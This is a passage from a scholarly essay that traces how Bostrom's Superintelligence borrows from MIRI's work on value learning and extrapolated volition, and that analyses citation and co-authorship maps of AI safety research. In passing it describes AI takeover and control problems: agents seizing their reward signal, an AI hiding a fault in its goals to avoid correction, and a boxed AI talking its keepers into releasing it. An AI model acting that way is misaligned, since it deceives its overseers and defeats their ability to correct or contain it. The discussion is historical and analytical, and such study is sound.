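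If nobody can write the values down, the machine might learn them. In 2001 Yudkowsky sketched a machine that would treat its programmers' instructions as evidence of what they meant, so that it could recognise a mistake in its own goals. In 2011 Dewey, then a MIRI research associate and later a researcher at FHI, defined such a machine mathematically. He was responding to the problem that agents that maximise a reward signal have a reason to seize control of the signal. His agent keeps a set of possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one.

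Bostrom rewrites Dewey's formula so that the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

sum over possible worlds w of [ P(w | evidence, a) × sum over utility functions U of ( U(w) × P(V(U) | w) ) ]

The first probability is how likely the world w is, given the action and what the agent knows. U(w) is how good that world is under U. V(U) is the statement that U meets the designers' criterion, such as describing what a particular person wants.

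Suppose a gardening robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting a pond or a lawn. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, so digging a pond at once is worth 0 on average. Asking first guarantees the right choice but reduces its value by 1, so asking is worth 9, and the robot asks. This works because the robot can't change the owner's wishes by asking about them. If V(U) only required the owner to say that he wanted U, the robot could gain by talking him into whichever garden was easiest to make.

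Bostrom mainly changes the formula by writing this criterion into it. Dewey assigns a probability to each utility function but doesn't say what would make one correct. Bostrom also lists remaining difficulties. The agent's set of possible worlds has to include the real one, but nineteenth-century physicists, for example, would probably have left out curved spacetime. If each step of the agent's own reasoning counts as an action, the agent has to evaluate those steps too, and never gets started. The agent must also have sensible beliefs before it becomes strong enough to resist correction.

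Some critics use the complexity of value to argue against Bostrom. They say that a machine that has to learn its goals must reason about them, and might then reason its way to ethical ones. But a value learner investigates which goals meet its criterion and never has to question the criterion itself. If that criterion is badly chosen, the machine could reason perfectly and still end up with terrible goals.

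### Coherent extrapolated volition

The designers still have to choose V, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed a way to do so without permanently fixing their own moral views. It said an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI should act where those improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky introduced the paper as an update that would be out of date within weeks, then added a note that this had taken two days.

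Ten years later Bostrom discussed the idea in several sections of chapter 13. He gives Yudkowsky's reasons for it, including that it might reduce conflict, because rival groups have less to fight over if an AI will consult everyone's extrapolated wishes. He then asks whose wishes should count. Animals and future people have interests but might have no vote, and giving every living person an equal share is attractive mainly because it is an obvious point for people to agree on.

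Bostrom also considers two alternatives. The first is to tell the AI to do what is morally right, on the assumption that a superintelligence would understand morality better than we do. This could go badly for humanity if the right action required a great sacrifice from us, and it has no clear meaning if there are no moral truths. The second is to have the AI choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one our extrapolated volition would prefer, which adds a moral limit to Yudkowsky's proposal. Bostrom does not settle on any of them. He also points out that philosophers had similar ideas before MIRI did. David Lewis, for instance, defined a person's values by what that person would want to want under ideal conditions.

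### Would the book survive without MIRI?

One way to test the book's dependence on MIRI is to remove MIRI's sources and see which chapters still have an argument. The table gives a rough judgement:

| Chapters | Main sources | Effect of removing MIRI's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: history, routes to superintelligence, its forms | Hanson, Moravec, the writer Vernor Vinge, Sandberg and Bostrom | Small, apart from the estimate about evolution that Shulman co-wrote |
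| 4–6: takeoff and takeover | Good, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | A weaker case for a sudden takeoff |
| 7–8: motives and the default outcome | Omohundro, Bostrom | Small |
| 9–10: control methods and types of AI | Bostrom, Armstrong, Yudkowsky | Some examples lost |
| 11: a world with many AIs | Hanson, Shulman | One section lost |
| 12–13: choosing and loading values | Yudkowsky, Dewey, Bostrom | Most of the argument lost |
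| 14–15: strategy | Bostrom, Hanson, Shulman | Small |

In the early and middle chapters, Bostrom often makes a general point and takes the illustration from Yudkowsky. One takeover scenario, in which an AI designs proteins and orders the DNA for them by post, comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Some of the evidence that confinement might fail also comes from Yudkowsky. In 2002 he played a boxed AI in text conversations with people who had been sure that nothing could persuade them to release it, and some of them released it. These examples make the book more vivid, but its argument doesn't depend on them, because an AI could have plenty of other ways to gain power or deceive its keepers.

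Chapter 11 depends more on Shulman, who argued in a MIRI report that teams of copied minds could act as "superorganisms", with members willing to die for the group. Bostrom adds that copying alone wouldn't be enough, because a selfish person and his copy would each care about himself and not the other.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, helps to show that the case for danger depends little on MIRI's work. The map derives the conclusion that extinction is a plausible default outcome from claims that include orthogonality, instrumental convergence and a superintelligence's power to take control of the world's resources. The first two come mainly from Bostrom and Omohundro, and the third is a general claim that several authors had made. That conclusion requires hardly any of the reasoning about what values to give a machine.

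Bostrom organises chapters 12 and 13, by contrast, around MIRI's proposals. Seven of the 39 notes to chapter 12 cite work by MIRI authors, including the notes supporting its main formula. Without that work, he could probably have written a different chapter on the same questions, starting from Lewis or from "ideal observer" theories in ethics. The book's most detailed ideas about a solution come from MIRI, but its account of the danger comes mostly from Oxford and from older writers on AI.

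### Later Oxford books

*Superintelligence* put these ideas into a single book from a university press, which made them easier to cite. A later writer who mentions orthogonality or extrapolated volition can cite Bostrom instead of Omohundro and Yudkowsky. If many writers do this, MIRI's share of citations falls even though its influence continues.

Three later books seem likely to show such a fall. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), written at FHI, surveys many risks to humanity's future, including AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, higher than for any other risk he considered. His argument is structured much like chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence*: an AI with the wrong goals would have reasons to protect itself, gain resources and prevent people from correcting it. But he relies on Stuart Russell and on the survey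 of AI researchers that Grace led to show that the concern is respectable. Neither is part of MIRI, though MIRI hosted Grace's project.

*What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, treats AI mainly as a way for values to become permanent. This could happen if an AI took over, or if the makers of a perfectly obedient AI used it to entrench their own views. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in the chapter they wrote together, that a superintelligence could preserve its makers' moral mistakes. On when such AI might arrive, MacAskill uses newer forecasting work by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

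Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that the transition to superintelligence has gone well and asks what people would do with their lives afterwards. The control problem plays almost no part in this argument, so finding few MIRI references there would not show that Bostrom had begun citing his own earlier book instead of MIRI's work.

The same difficulty affects any comparison across the three books. Direct citation of MIRI could fall because authors now cite *Superintelligence* for the same ideas, or because they spend less time on technical problems where MIRI is the obvious source. No published count separates these explanations. A fair count would cover only passages on shared ideas, such as instrumental convergence, and record which works each author cites for them. Until someone does this, a general fall in direct citation is plausible, but there is no proof that *Superintelligence*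 has replaced MIRI as a source in these books. The clearest evidence of such substitution comes from MIRI.

### MIRI's first research agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research programme in the year that *Superintelligence* appeared. It cites the book twelve times, with references to seven chapters, and uses the book's definition of superintelligence. It cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI only twice.

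Some of the twelve citations are for ideas that came from MIRI. When MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein explain why an AI must learn what to value, they cite chapter 12 rather than Dewey's paper. When they suggest that an AI could work out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think, they cite chapter 13 rather than Yudkowsky's 2004 paper. Neither paper is in their reference list. A citation count would therefore show MIRI borrowing from Oxford, even though the Oxford book took these ideas from MIRI.

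This substitution was incomplete. They still cite Yudkowsky's 2011 paper for the complexity of human intentions and Omohundro for the claim that most agents want resources. They may have preferred *Superintelligence* simply because outside readers were more likely to accept a book from Oxford University Press than an informal report from 2004.

The agenda lists 15 open problems, each with a suggestion for further reading. Three of the suggestions are works from Oxford:

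- Utility indifference, or how to make an agent accept a change of goals without trying to cause or prevent it. The suggested reading is Armstrong's companion paper to "Corrigibility".
- Domesticity, or how to make an agent keep its effects on the world small. The suggested reading is a 2012 paper on confined AI by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.
- Normative uncertainty, or how to act when one is unsure what morality requires. The suggested reading is MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis.

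Domesticity is harder than it sounds because an AI can't have literally no effect on the physical world. Its memory is physical, and whatever it tells its programmers may influence what they do next. Normative uncertainty is difficult because the possible mistakes can differ so much in size. Someone who thinks an action is probably harmless but might be gravely wrong may therefore not want to follow the more probable view.

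All three Oxford suggestions fall among the seven problems about correcting an AI or choosing its values. The other eight problems are about designing an agent that reasons reliably, and every suggestion there is either work by MIRI researchers or a report MIRI published. One of these problems is how an agent can predict the results of actions it will not take. Another is how it can trust a successor smarter than itself when it can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. FHI researchers had written much less on such questions, so the two institutes' research overlapped more on control and values than on the theory of agents.

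The reference list as a whole also draws little on Oxford. Of its 56 entries, three are by FHI staff and one is MacAskill's Oxford thesis, while 20 are by MIRI researchers or published by MIRI.

### What the reference lists share

Eight entries appear in both the agenda and *Superintelligence*, among them Good's 1965 paper, Omohundro's paper and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Two more works appear in both, but in different versions. The book lists Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on complex values under the title of MIRI's own edition, while the agenda uses the title in the conference proceedings. The book and the agenda also cite different editions of a textbook on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A program that matches entries by title and year would miss both works.

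With ten shared works, the bibliographic coupling is 10/√(470 × 56), or about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for "Corrigibility" and Armstrong's companion paper earlier. Much of the difference comes from length, since the book could score no more than about 0.35 even if it cited every work the agenda cites. Bostrom cites ten of the agenda's 56 sources, or 18 per cent. Four of the ten are by MIRI authors and none is by anyone at FHI. Coupling doesn't count the most obvious link between the two documents, the twelve times one cites the other.

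The agenda also contains a citation that would mislead anyone counting links between the institutes. For the shutdown problem, Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2015 work under their own two names, but the work listed under those names and that year is an unrelated report on reasoning under logical uncertainty. They almost certainly meant "Corrigibility", the institutes' best-known joint paper, which has the same first two authors but is missing from the list.

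### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, aimed at systems more like those companies were building. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, begins with a team that asks an AI to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be happy with a plan to rent some computers and search for drugs, but unhappy with a plan to fill the countryside with robotic laboratories. Taylor and colleagues suggest that many of the dangers in *Superintelligence* would become less serious if programmers could define "without doing anything drastic".

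Oxford work again helps to explain why the problem matters. Taylor and colleagues cite "Corrigibility" and Armstrong's companion paper together for examples of simple goals that backfire. They cite Bostrom's Oxford book alongside Yudkowsky's 2008 MIRI chapter for the danger that an AI would hide a fault in its goals to avoid correction.

The agenda's methods come from machine learning. One of its eight topics is how a system can detect that its training data are ambiguous, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with the story of the tank-spotting network. A better system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask about such cases. The possible solutions they discuss include classifiers that track their own uncertainty and "active learners" that choose which examples people should label. Yudkowsky had told the tank story in his 2008 chapter, but the agenda cites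 a 1992 work by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, so the citation identifies an earlier source without showing how the story reached MIRI.

Another topic, on measuring an AI's side effects, continues work on the problem that the first agenda called domesticity, Bostrom's term for it in chapter 9. Taylor and colleagues also say that conversations with Christiano inspired some of their topics. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda from the same year by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and universities in California. By then, machine learning researchers in California mattered at least as much to MIRI's technical plans as anyone at Oxford.

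### Popular books

MIRI had also used an Oxford author to reach the public. It commissioned *Smarter Than Us*, a short book that Armstrong wrote at FHI, and published it in early 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence*. Armstrong argues that a machine's intelligence would give it power, as ours gave us power over stronger animals, and that nobody yet knows how to tell a machine precisely what we want. The second point is the complexity of value in plain language. Although MIRI paid for and distributed the book, it is not a joint work under the byline rule, because it has one author with one affiliation.

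MIRI produced a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and an online group worked through the book section by section on LessWrong. In *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a reference page with several contributors, Yudkowsky describes it as the original book-length introduction to alignment theory. This is generous, given how much the book's chapters on values owe to him, and it suggests that he saw the Oxford book as an account of a field he shared with Bostrom.

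Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives much less attention to the questions in those chapters. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training, without understanding what goals the systems acquire, and that a superintelligence grown this way would kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development worldwide. In 2014 Bostrom could treat the choice between extrapolated volition and moral permissibility as a practical question for designers, but that choice hardly matters yet if designers can't reliably give a machine the goal they choose.

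The argument of the 2025 book still depends on something like orthogonality and instrumental convergence, because a machine with strange goals is deadly only if intelligence doesn't correct those goals and if most goals give it reasons to take resources from people. But Yudkowsky had been making versions of both points for more than fifteen years by then, so the presence or absence of a citation to Bostrom would not show whether the book's account drew on Oxford's. The book's notes are a poor guide to its influences in any case, since Yudkowsky and Soares put much of their supporting discussion on a website.

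## Maps built from co-authorship

Several researchers have mapped AI safety research using co-authorship rather than citations. None of them aimed to compare FHI with MIRI, and only one of the maps allows that comparison.

### Ties between organisations

Riedel and Deibel released their database in December 2020, partly to help donors judge safety organisations by their research. They credited papers to 17 organisations, including FHI, MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. They tried to find everything these organisations had produced since 2016 in a traditional format, such as a journal article, conference paper, report or preprint, and collected about 360 items. The database has about 570 more, including blog posts and older papers, but its coverage of these is patchy, and they are left out of the main calculations.

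A matrix shows how much the organisations worked together. A cell gives the share of the row organisation's papers that also belong to the column organisation, with separate figures for technical work and for "meta" work on subjects such as forecasting and policy. The diagonal cells instead give the share of an organisation's papers that it wrote without any of the other 16.

FHI and MIRI therefore have two cells in common, one in each institute's row. Riedel and Deibel give the figures only in the image of the matrix. They don't discuss the figures in their text or name either institute's main partners there. The table below is a partial reconstruction that applies the same support rule to the five works from 2016 to 2020 in the earlier tally.

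| Work | Organisations credited | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | DeepMind, FHI, MIRI | 1/3 |
| Leike and colleagues, 2016 | MIRI | 1 |
| Grace and co-authors, survey, 2018 | AI Impacts, FHI | 1/2 |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | MIRI | 1 |
| Levinstein and Soares, 2020 | MIRI | 1 |

Only Armstrong's paper with Orseau connects FHI to MIRI, and Armstrong represents both institutes on it. MIRI has four of the five papers and FHI has two, so the shared paper counts as a quarter in MIRI's row and a half in FHI's. In the full database FHI's figure is probably much lower, because Riedel and Deibel name FHI, but not MIRI, among the largest contributors to technical safety research, along with DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

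"Racing to the Precipice" may be a second link. It appeared online in 2015 and in print in 2016, and Riedel and Deibel date articles by publication. If they used the 2016 date and credited MIRI for Shulman's work on the paper, the matrix would record a link between the institutes in "meta" work too.

The starting date matters more, because five of the six works that count as joint under the byline rule, including "Corrigibility", appeared before 2016. The two institutes could therefore have collaborated closely between 2012 and 2015 and still have a low figure in the matrix.

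Leaving out blog posts probably affects MIRI more than FHI, and it can change the direction of a trend. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but Riedel and Deibel note that the count would have risen if they had included web posts. They could not explain the fall. Some of the missing papers may have been too recent for the organisations to have reported.

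The matrix can also make an organisation look more isolated than it was. The universities where Leike and Levinstein worked are not among the 17, so their papers with MIRI authors count as papers by MIRI alone.

Comparing Oxford with the Bay Area would take more than the two FHI–MIRI cells, because the database also lists the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford and CHAI, OpenAI and AI Impacts in the Bay Area. The survey of AI researchers connects the two places through FHI and AI Impacts, however one treats MIRI's role as host. The total would have to be counted again from the list of papers, because adding up the cells would count a paper with three organisations more than once.

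### How much one paper counts

Riedel and Deibel divide the credit for a paper equally among its organisations. For "Safely Interruptible Agents", FHI, MIRI and DeepMind get a third each, so two thirds of the credit goes to Armstrong's organisations and one third to Orseau's. Dividing the credit between Armstrong and Orseau first would give DeepMind a half and FHI and MIRI a quarter each. Riedel and Deibel acknowledge that equal division will often misrepresent who supported the work, but they had no practical way to measure each organisation's support.

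A newer map gives weights to the ties themselves. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, is based on 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. In its network of people, each pair of authors on a paper with n authors gets a tie of

1/√(n − 1)

In its network of institutions, a paper with a authors from one institution and b from another creates a tie of

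ln(1 + a × b)

"Corrigibility", which Soares presented in January 2015, falls just inside the period. It has four authors, so each of its six pairs has a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Three of the pairs join Armstrong to someone at MIRI, so half of the paper's total weight links the two institutes. The institutional tie is ln(1 + 3 × 1), about 1.39. With two authors from each institute, it would be ln 5, about 1.61. Because of the logarithm, each further author adds less to the tie than the one before.

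Applied literally, the institutional formula counts Armstrong twice for "Safely Interruptible Agents", once as an FHI author and once as a MIRI author. This produces a tie of ln 2, or 0.69, between the institutes, half as strong as the one from "Corrigibility". In the network of people, Armstrong's tie to Orseau has a weight of 1, more than any tie in "Corrigibility".

The students attribute their formula for pairs to Mark Newman, but his 2001 version divides by n − 1 without taking the square root. The difference is large for papers with many authors. The table compares the total weight of "Corrigibility" with that of a 26-author report.

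| Weight of each pair | 4 authors | 26 authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 325 | 54 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 3.5 | 65 | 19 |
| 1/(n − 1) | 2 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Equal total for every paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The students' version therefore reduces the influence of large teams much less than Newman's does. This probably matters in their corpus, where 1,815 different people wrote 200 papers, an average of at least nine authors per paper. FHI and MIRI researchers mostly wrote in groups of two to four. Even if the corpus included all their joint papers, those papers would carry little weight compared with a large company's report.

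### People in the middle

One component contains more than 95 per cent of the authors in the Columbia network and 95.6 per cent of the institutions, leaving about 16 institutions outside it. With teams this large, a few people who each appear on two or three papers can connect almost everyone. FHI and MIRI could both be in the main component even if no paper has authors from both.

To find the people who connect the network, the students measured betweenness, which is how often an author lies on the shortest path between two others. Authors with more than one affiliation in the corpus were fewer than 10 per cent of the total but over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career, often between a university and a company. Leike's and Hubinger's careers followed a similar course.

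A tenth of the authors can fill 60 per cent of the top quarter only if fewer than one author in six is above the 75th percentile. That would happen if most authors tied at zero, which is likely because an author with a single paper never lies on a shortest path between others. All of that author's collaborators signed the same paper, so they already have direct ties to one another.

It also means that some of the result comes from the method. An author usually needs at least two papers in the corpus to show two affiliations, and always needs at least two to have any betweenness. A fairer comparison would include only authors with two or more papers. People who changed institutions may well still stand out in that group, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell.

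In their study of the division between AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller left out authors with a single paper, which reduced their network from 20,690 authors to 4,564. They found that the top 1 per cent of these, about 46 people, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and is extremely fragile.

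Their own comparisons with chance weaken this conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the paths, so almost any division of this network would seem to depend on a few people. Removing the 100 best-connected authors necessarily reduced the share of the top 1 per cent to zero, because the 100 included all 46 authors in that group.

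Roytburg and Miller also write that the real network falls apart much faster than the random ones. Their figures for the top 5 per cent show otherwise:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Randomly rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The real network lost about as much as the one with shuffled labels and less than the rewired one.

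The same caution applies to FHI and MIRI. Their joint work depends on Armstrong and Yudkowsky. To interpret that dependence, one would need to know how often two people account for all the joint work between two small institutes. If this is common, the dependence reflects the institutes' small size more than a divide between Oxford and Berkeley.

### Which groups the maps compare

A map can only show divisions between the groups its makers chose. The Columbia students report an assortativity of 0.087 for their network of institutions. Assortativity measures the tendency of ties to stay within groups, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that no ties cross between groups. With two groups of equal size, 0.087 would mean that about 54 per cent of ties stayed within a group, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

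The students do not define the groups behind this number, but they write of "same-type clusters", so they probably sorted institutions into universities, companies and nonprofits. They take the low score to mean that collaboration between different kinds of institution holds AI safety together. They see the field less as unified than as a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence. A score close to zero would fit a unified field just as well, because sector would have little effect on who collaborates there either. The network of people is better evidence for separate groups, because academic and company authors form distinct clusters in it.

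Neither reading helps much in judging the link between Oxford and Berkeley. FHI was part of a university and MIRI is a nonprofit, so a paper they wrote together would count as a tie across sectors, while a paper by FHI and a Berkeley professor would count as a tie within one, even though both papers join the two places. The score could stay near zero whether the places were closely or barely connected.

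The students don't mention FHI or MIRI when discussing their results. One reader noticed that the graph of institutions placed Anthropic next to Oxford and DeepMind next to Berkeley, and suggested that Anthropic's links with effective altruism might explain the first pairing. "Oxford" and "Berkeley" are presumably the universities, in which case Oxford's papers would include FHI's, but Berkeley's would not include MIRI's. Distance on such a graph is weak evidence because it depends partly on how the software arranges the points.

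Roytburg and Miller found a much sharper division. Of the ties between authors in their network, 83.1 per cent stayed inside safety or inside ethics. The figure was 73.5 per cent for authors in safety alone and 68.2 per cent for those in ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie that crosses the divide counts against each field separately but only once overall. The three percentages are consistent with about 2.8 ties inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics for every tie between the fields. On the scale the Columbia students used, those proportions give about 0.66, far above the students' 0.087.

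Much of this gap may come from the way Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They searched each paper for 114 terms from safety research and 102 from ethics, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and scored each author by the terms in that author's papers. Co-authors therefore share at least part of their score. An author whose papers contain only safety terms cannot have written with someone whose papers contain only ethics terms, because their joint paper would have given one of them a mixed record. Any tie between the two groups must therefore involve an author with a mixed record whose score places them in one group.

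Just over half of the 4,564 authors have such a record, so the 83.1 per cent figure overstates how naturally they divide into two camps. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it separates each author's label from the papers that produced it. Labelling authors by institute would avoid the problem, because a person at FHI does not become a member of MIRI by writing with someone there.

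In this study, FHI and MIRI both fall within safety. Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms includes "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", so a paper on such a subject co-written by researchers at the two institutes would raise the share of ties inside safety. Even if researchers at FHI and MIRI had never written together, safety would still look like one field from the outside, as long as enough other people connected its members.

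### What gets into the corpus

The Columbia students chose their 200 papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started with landmark papers and added others they found through social media, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the publication lists of prominent researchers. They then checked their selection against four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, recommendations from CHAI, a Harvard course syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. None of the four comes from Oxford, and two have close ties to the Bay Area, which may have made FHI's work on policy and philosophy less likely to be included.

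Readers thought 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has contributed to about 185 papers by itself. Adding the lists that similar programmes publish would bring in perhaps 400 to 500, many of them missing from the corpus. The students agreed that a larger and less selective corpus would be an important check, and said they planned to try one. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of a field spread over several disciplines.

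The same reader suspected that such programmes make universities look more central than they are, since a student may do the research with a mentor at a company but list a university as their affiliation. The students agreed that this was possible and promised to look into it. The paper on learned optimisation, from MIRI's summer programme, raises a similar difficulty because it lists no affiliations.

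Another reader suggested adding citations. The students replied that they had considered it but had found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and they noted that a citation can be a criticism. They also promised a follow-up with corrected graphs, but in June 2026 the post still had the original ones.

A larger corpus doesn't necessarily help to map FHI and MIRI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards. It used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and 2,328 were classified as AI safety. Of these, 91 per cent (2,113) date from 2024 or later, when FHI was closing or closed and MIRI had turned to policy. The subjects also differ from those of FHI and MIRI. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network,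 accounts for 657 papers, agent foundations for 27, and strategy and forecasting for eight.

The project counts papers by organisation in two ways. When it credits only the organisation that led the work, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it credits every affiliation, DeepMind comes first with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. "Corrigibility" would probably count only for MIRI under the first method, and would count for both MIRI and FHI under the second. The written results mention neither institute.

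The project could link only about 600 of the safety papers to a safety organisation or funder on its list, and it estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. It linked five of nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, or 16 per cent. As the field grows, institutes like FHI and MIRI make up a smaller share of any general map, however close they were to each other.

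The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of articles on AI safety. Oxford enters the top ten only when the count is limited to highly cited articles. Because the count covers the whole university, it does not show how many of Oxford's articles came from FHI, or whether their authors had ever worked with anyone at MIRI.

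## Maps built from references and text

Maps built by comparing reference lists or wording can show ties that co-authorship does not. Researchers have made several, and the results depend heavily on which documents they included.

### Ten clusters of research on catastrophe

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) mapped the literature on disasters that could kill much of humanity or cause its extinction. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They compared the documents' reference lists by bibliographic coupling, with fractional counting. They then used VOSviewer, a program for mapping literature, to sort the documents into clusters with a modularity-based method.

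The final map excludes most of the documents. About half had too little in common with the main group to connect to it. Jehn and colleagues also removed clusters of five or fewer documents, and any document that shared only one reference with the rest. They then read titles and abstracts and dropped eight clusters that a majority of the team judged irrelevant. Some writers use "existential risk" to mean, for example, the danger an illness poses to a patient. The team later dropped three more clusters that had very few relevant documents, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

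The rule about shared references is more likely to exclude short technical papers. Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference, for example, has three references, so it could stay on the map only if other documents cited at least two of them. A long philosophical article could meet the same requirement with a small fraction of its references.

Several works by people at FHI and MIRI appear in the review's descriptions of the clusters:

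| Work | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk" | Foundations |
| Bostrom's 2013 paper on why reducing existential risk should be a global priority | Foundations |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 paper on settling other galaxies | Foundations |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | Governance |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases in the same book | Reasoning and risk |
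| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", 2014 | Artificial intelligence |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, "Racing to the Precipice", 2016 | Artificial intelligence |
| Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020 | Global resilience and food security |
| Fisher and Sandberg's 2022 paper on governing climate risk | Climate change |

The other four clusters cover pandemics, transhumanism, risk management and new biotechnologies.

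Bostrom's work appears in three clusters, and work by FHI staff appears in at least five. The map therefore divides FHI's own work, mostly by subject. For example, *Global Catastrophic Risks* is in the Governance cluster, but Yudkowsky's chapter in it is in Reasoning and risk, alongside psychological research on how people judge danger. The chapter is about biases, so it draws on different sources from the book as a whole, which covers many kinds of disaster.

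FHI and MIRI could still have separate literatures within a single subject. The two AI works in the table are a poor test of this, because each has authors with ties to both institutes. A better test would check whether the program groups AI papers written entirely at FHI with AI papers written entirely at MIRI. Yudkowsky's chapter on biases is a MIRI work, but it wouldn't qualify because it isn't mainly about AI.

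The position of any one work also means little. VOSviewer assigns each document to one cluster, and it grouped Ord's survey of existential risks with research on feeding people after a volcanic eruption or nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the book and this research share an interdisciplinary outlook.

Documents in different clusters can still share many references. The two largest overlaps on the map are between Foundations and Artificial intelligence, and between Foundations and Climate change. Jehn and colleagues attribute the overlap with AI to the early scholars of existential risk, many of whom were particularly interested in advanced AI. Bostrom, whose work appears in both clusters, fits this explanation.

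Cluster size probably contributes as well, because the strength of an overlap is a sum over pairs of documents, and AI and climate change have the most papers. If a cluster of 100 documents is equally similar, on average, to a cluster of 200 and a cluster of 40, it forms 20,000 pairs with the larger one and 4,000 with the smaller, so the overlap with the larger one would look five times as strong. Dividing each overlap by the number of pairs would show whether Foundations is unusually close to AI.

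The Foundations cluster also contains a paper missing from the earlier tally of joint works. Seth Baum wrote "Long-term trajectories of human civilization" (2019) with 13 co-authors, including Armstrong, Hanson and Sandberg from FHI and Sotala, who had earlier worked with MIRI. The paper counts as joint under the career rule and would raise that rule's total from 12 to 13.

### A corpus built on Bostrom's terms

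Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and the book he edited with Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" to prominence in 2008. A search for those two phrases is therefore likely to find writers who followed Bostrom. The search works well for FHI's research on humanity's future, but a MIRI proof about reflective oracles or logical uncertainty need not contain either phrase. If FHI's philosophers and MIRI's mathematicians drew on separate sources, the separation might not show up in this corpus because it contains too little of the mathematics.

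Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that their search favours broad discussion over technical detail. As an example, they cite a study by Jehn and others of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, which the search missed because the study never uses the search terms. The search could also miss a paper that uses the terms only in its body, if OpenAlex didn't have the full text.

OpenAlex also can't identify the institutes. It mainly records universities and does not divide them into smaller units, so FHI's papers count as Oxford's. MIRI is not part of a university. Jehn and colleagues name FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters as organisations where many of the most prolific authors worked, but they could not get this from OpenAlex's affiliations. MIRI's absence from this list is unsurprising,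 since most of its research was about AI alone.

In 2015 Ben Goertzel published a critique of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas about AI risk, arguing that they treat possible dangers as likely ones. The search found his paper, but the coupling analysis left it outside the main network. Jehn and colleagues explain that this can happen when a document shares few references with the others, or when OpenAlex has an incomplete or incorrect copy of its reference list, in which case the gap on the map reflects only an error in the catalogue.

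### A map of wording from 2022

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses a corpus that suits MIRI much better, with text from research papers, books, blogs, wikis, interviews and forums. MIRI's website supplied 479 items, the most of any site in the paper's list of blogs. That list does not include FHI's site.

The map uses only the two largest sources that did not duplicate others: 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum, collected in March 2022, and 707 alignment papers from a preprint server. The set of papers extends Riedel and Deibel's database. The map therefore leaves out anything on MIRI's own website that did not also appear on the forum or as a preprint, as well as journal articles and book chapters that FHI never released as preprints.

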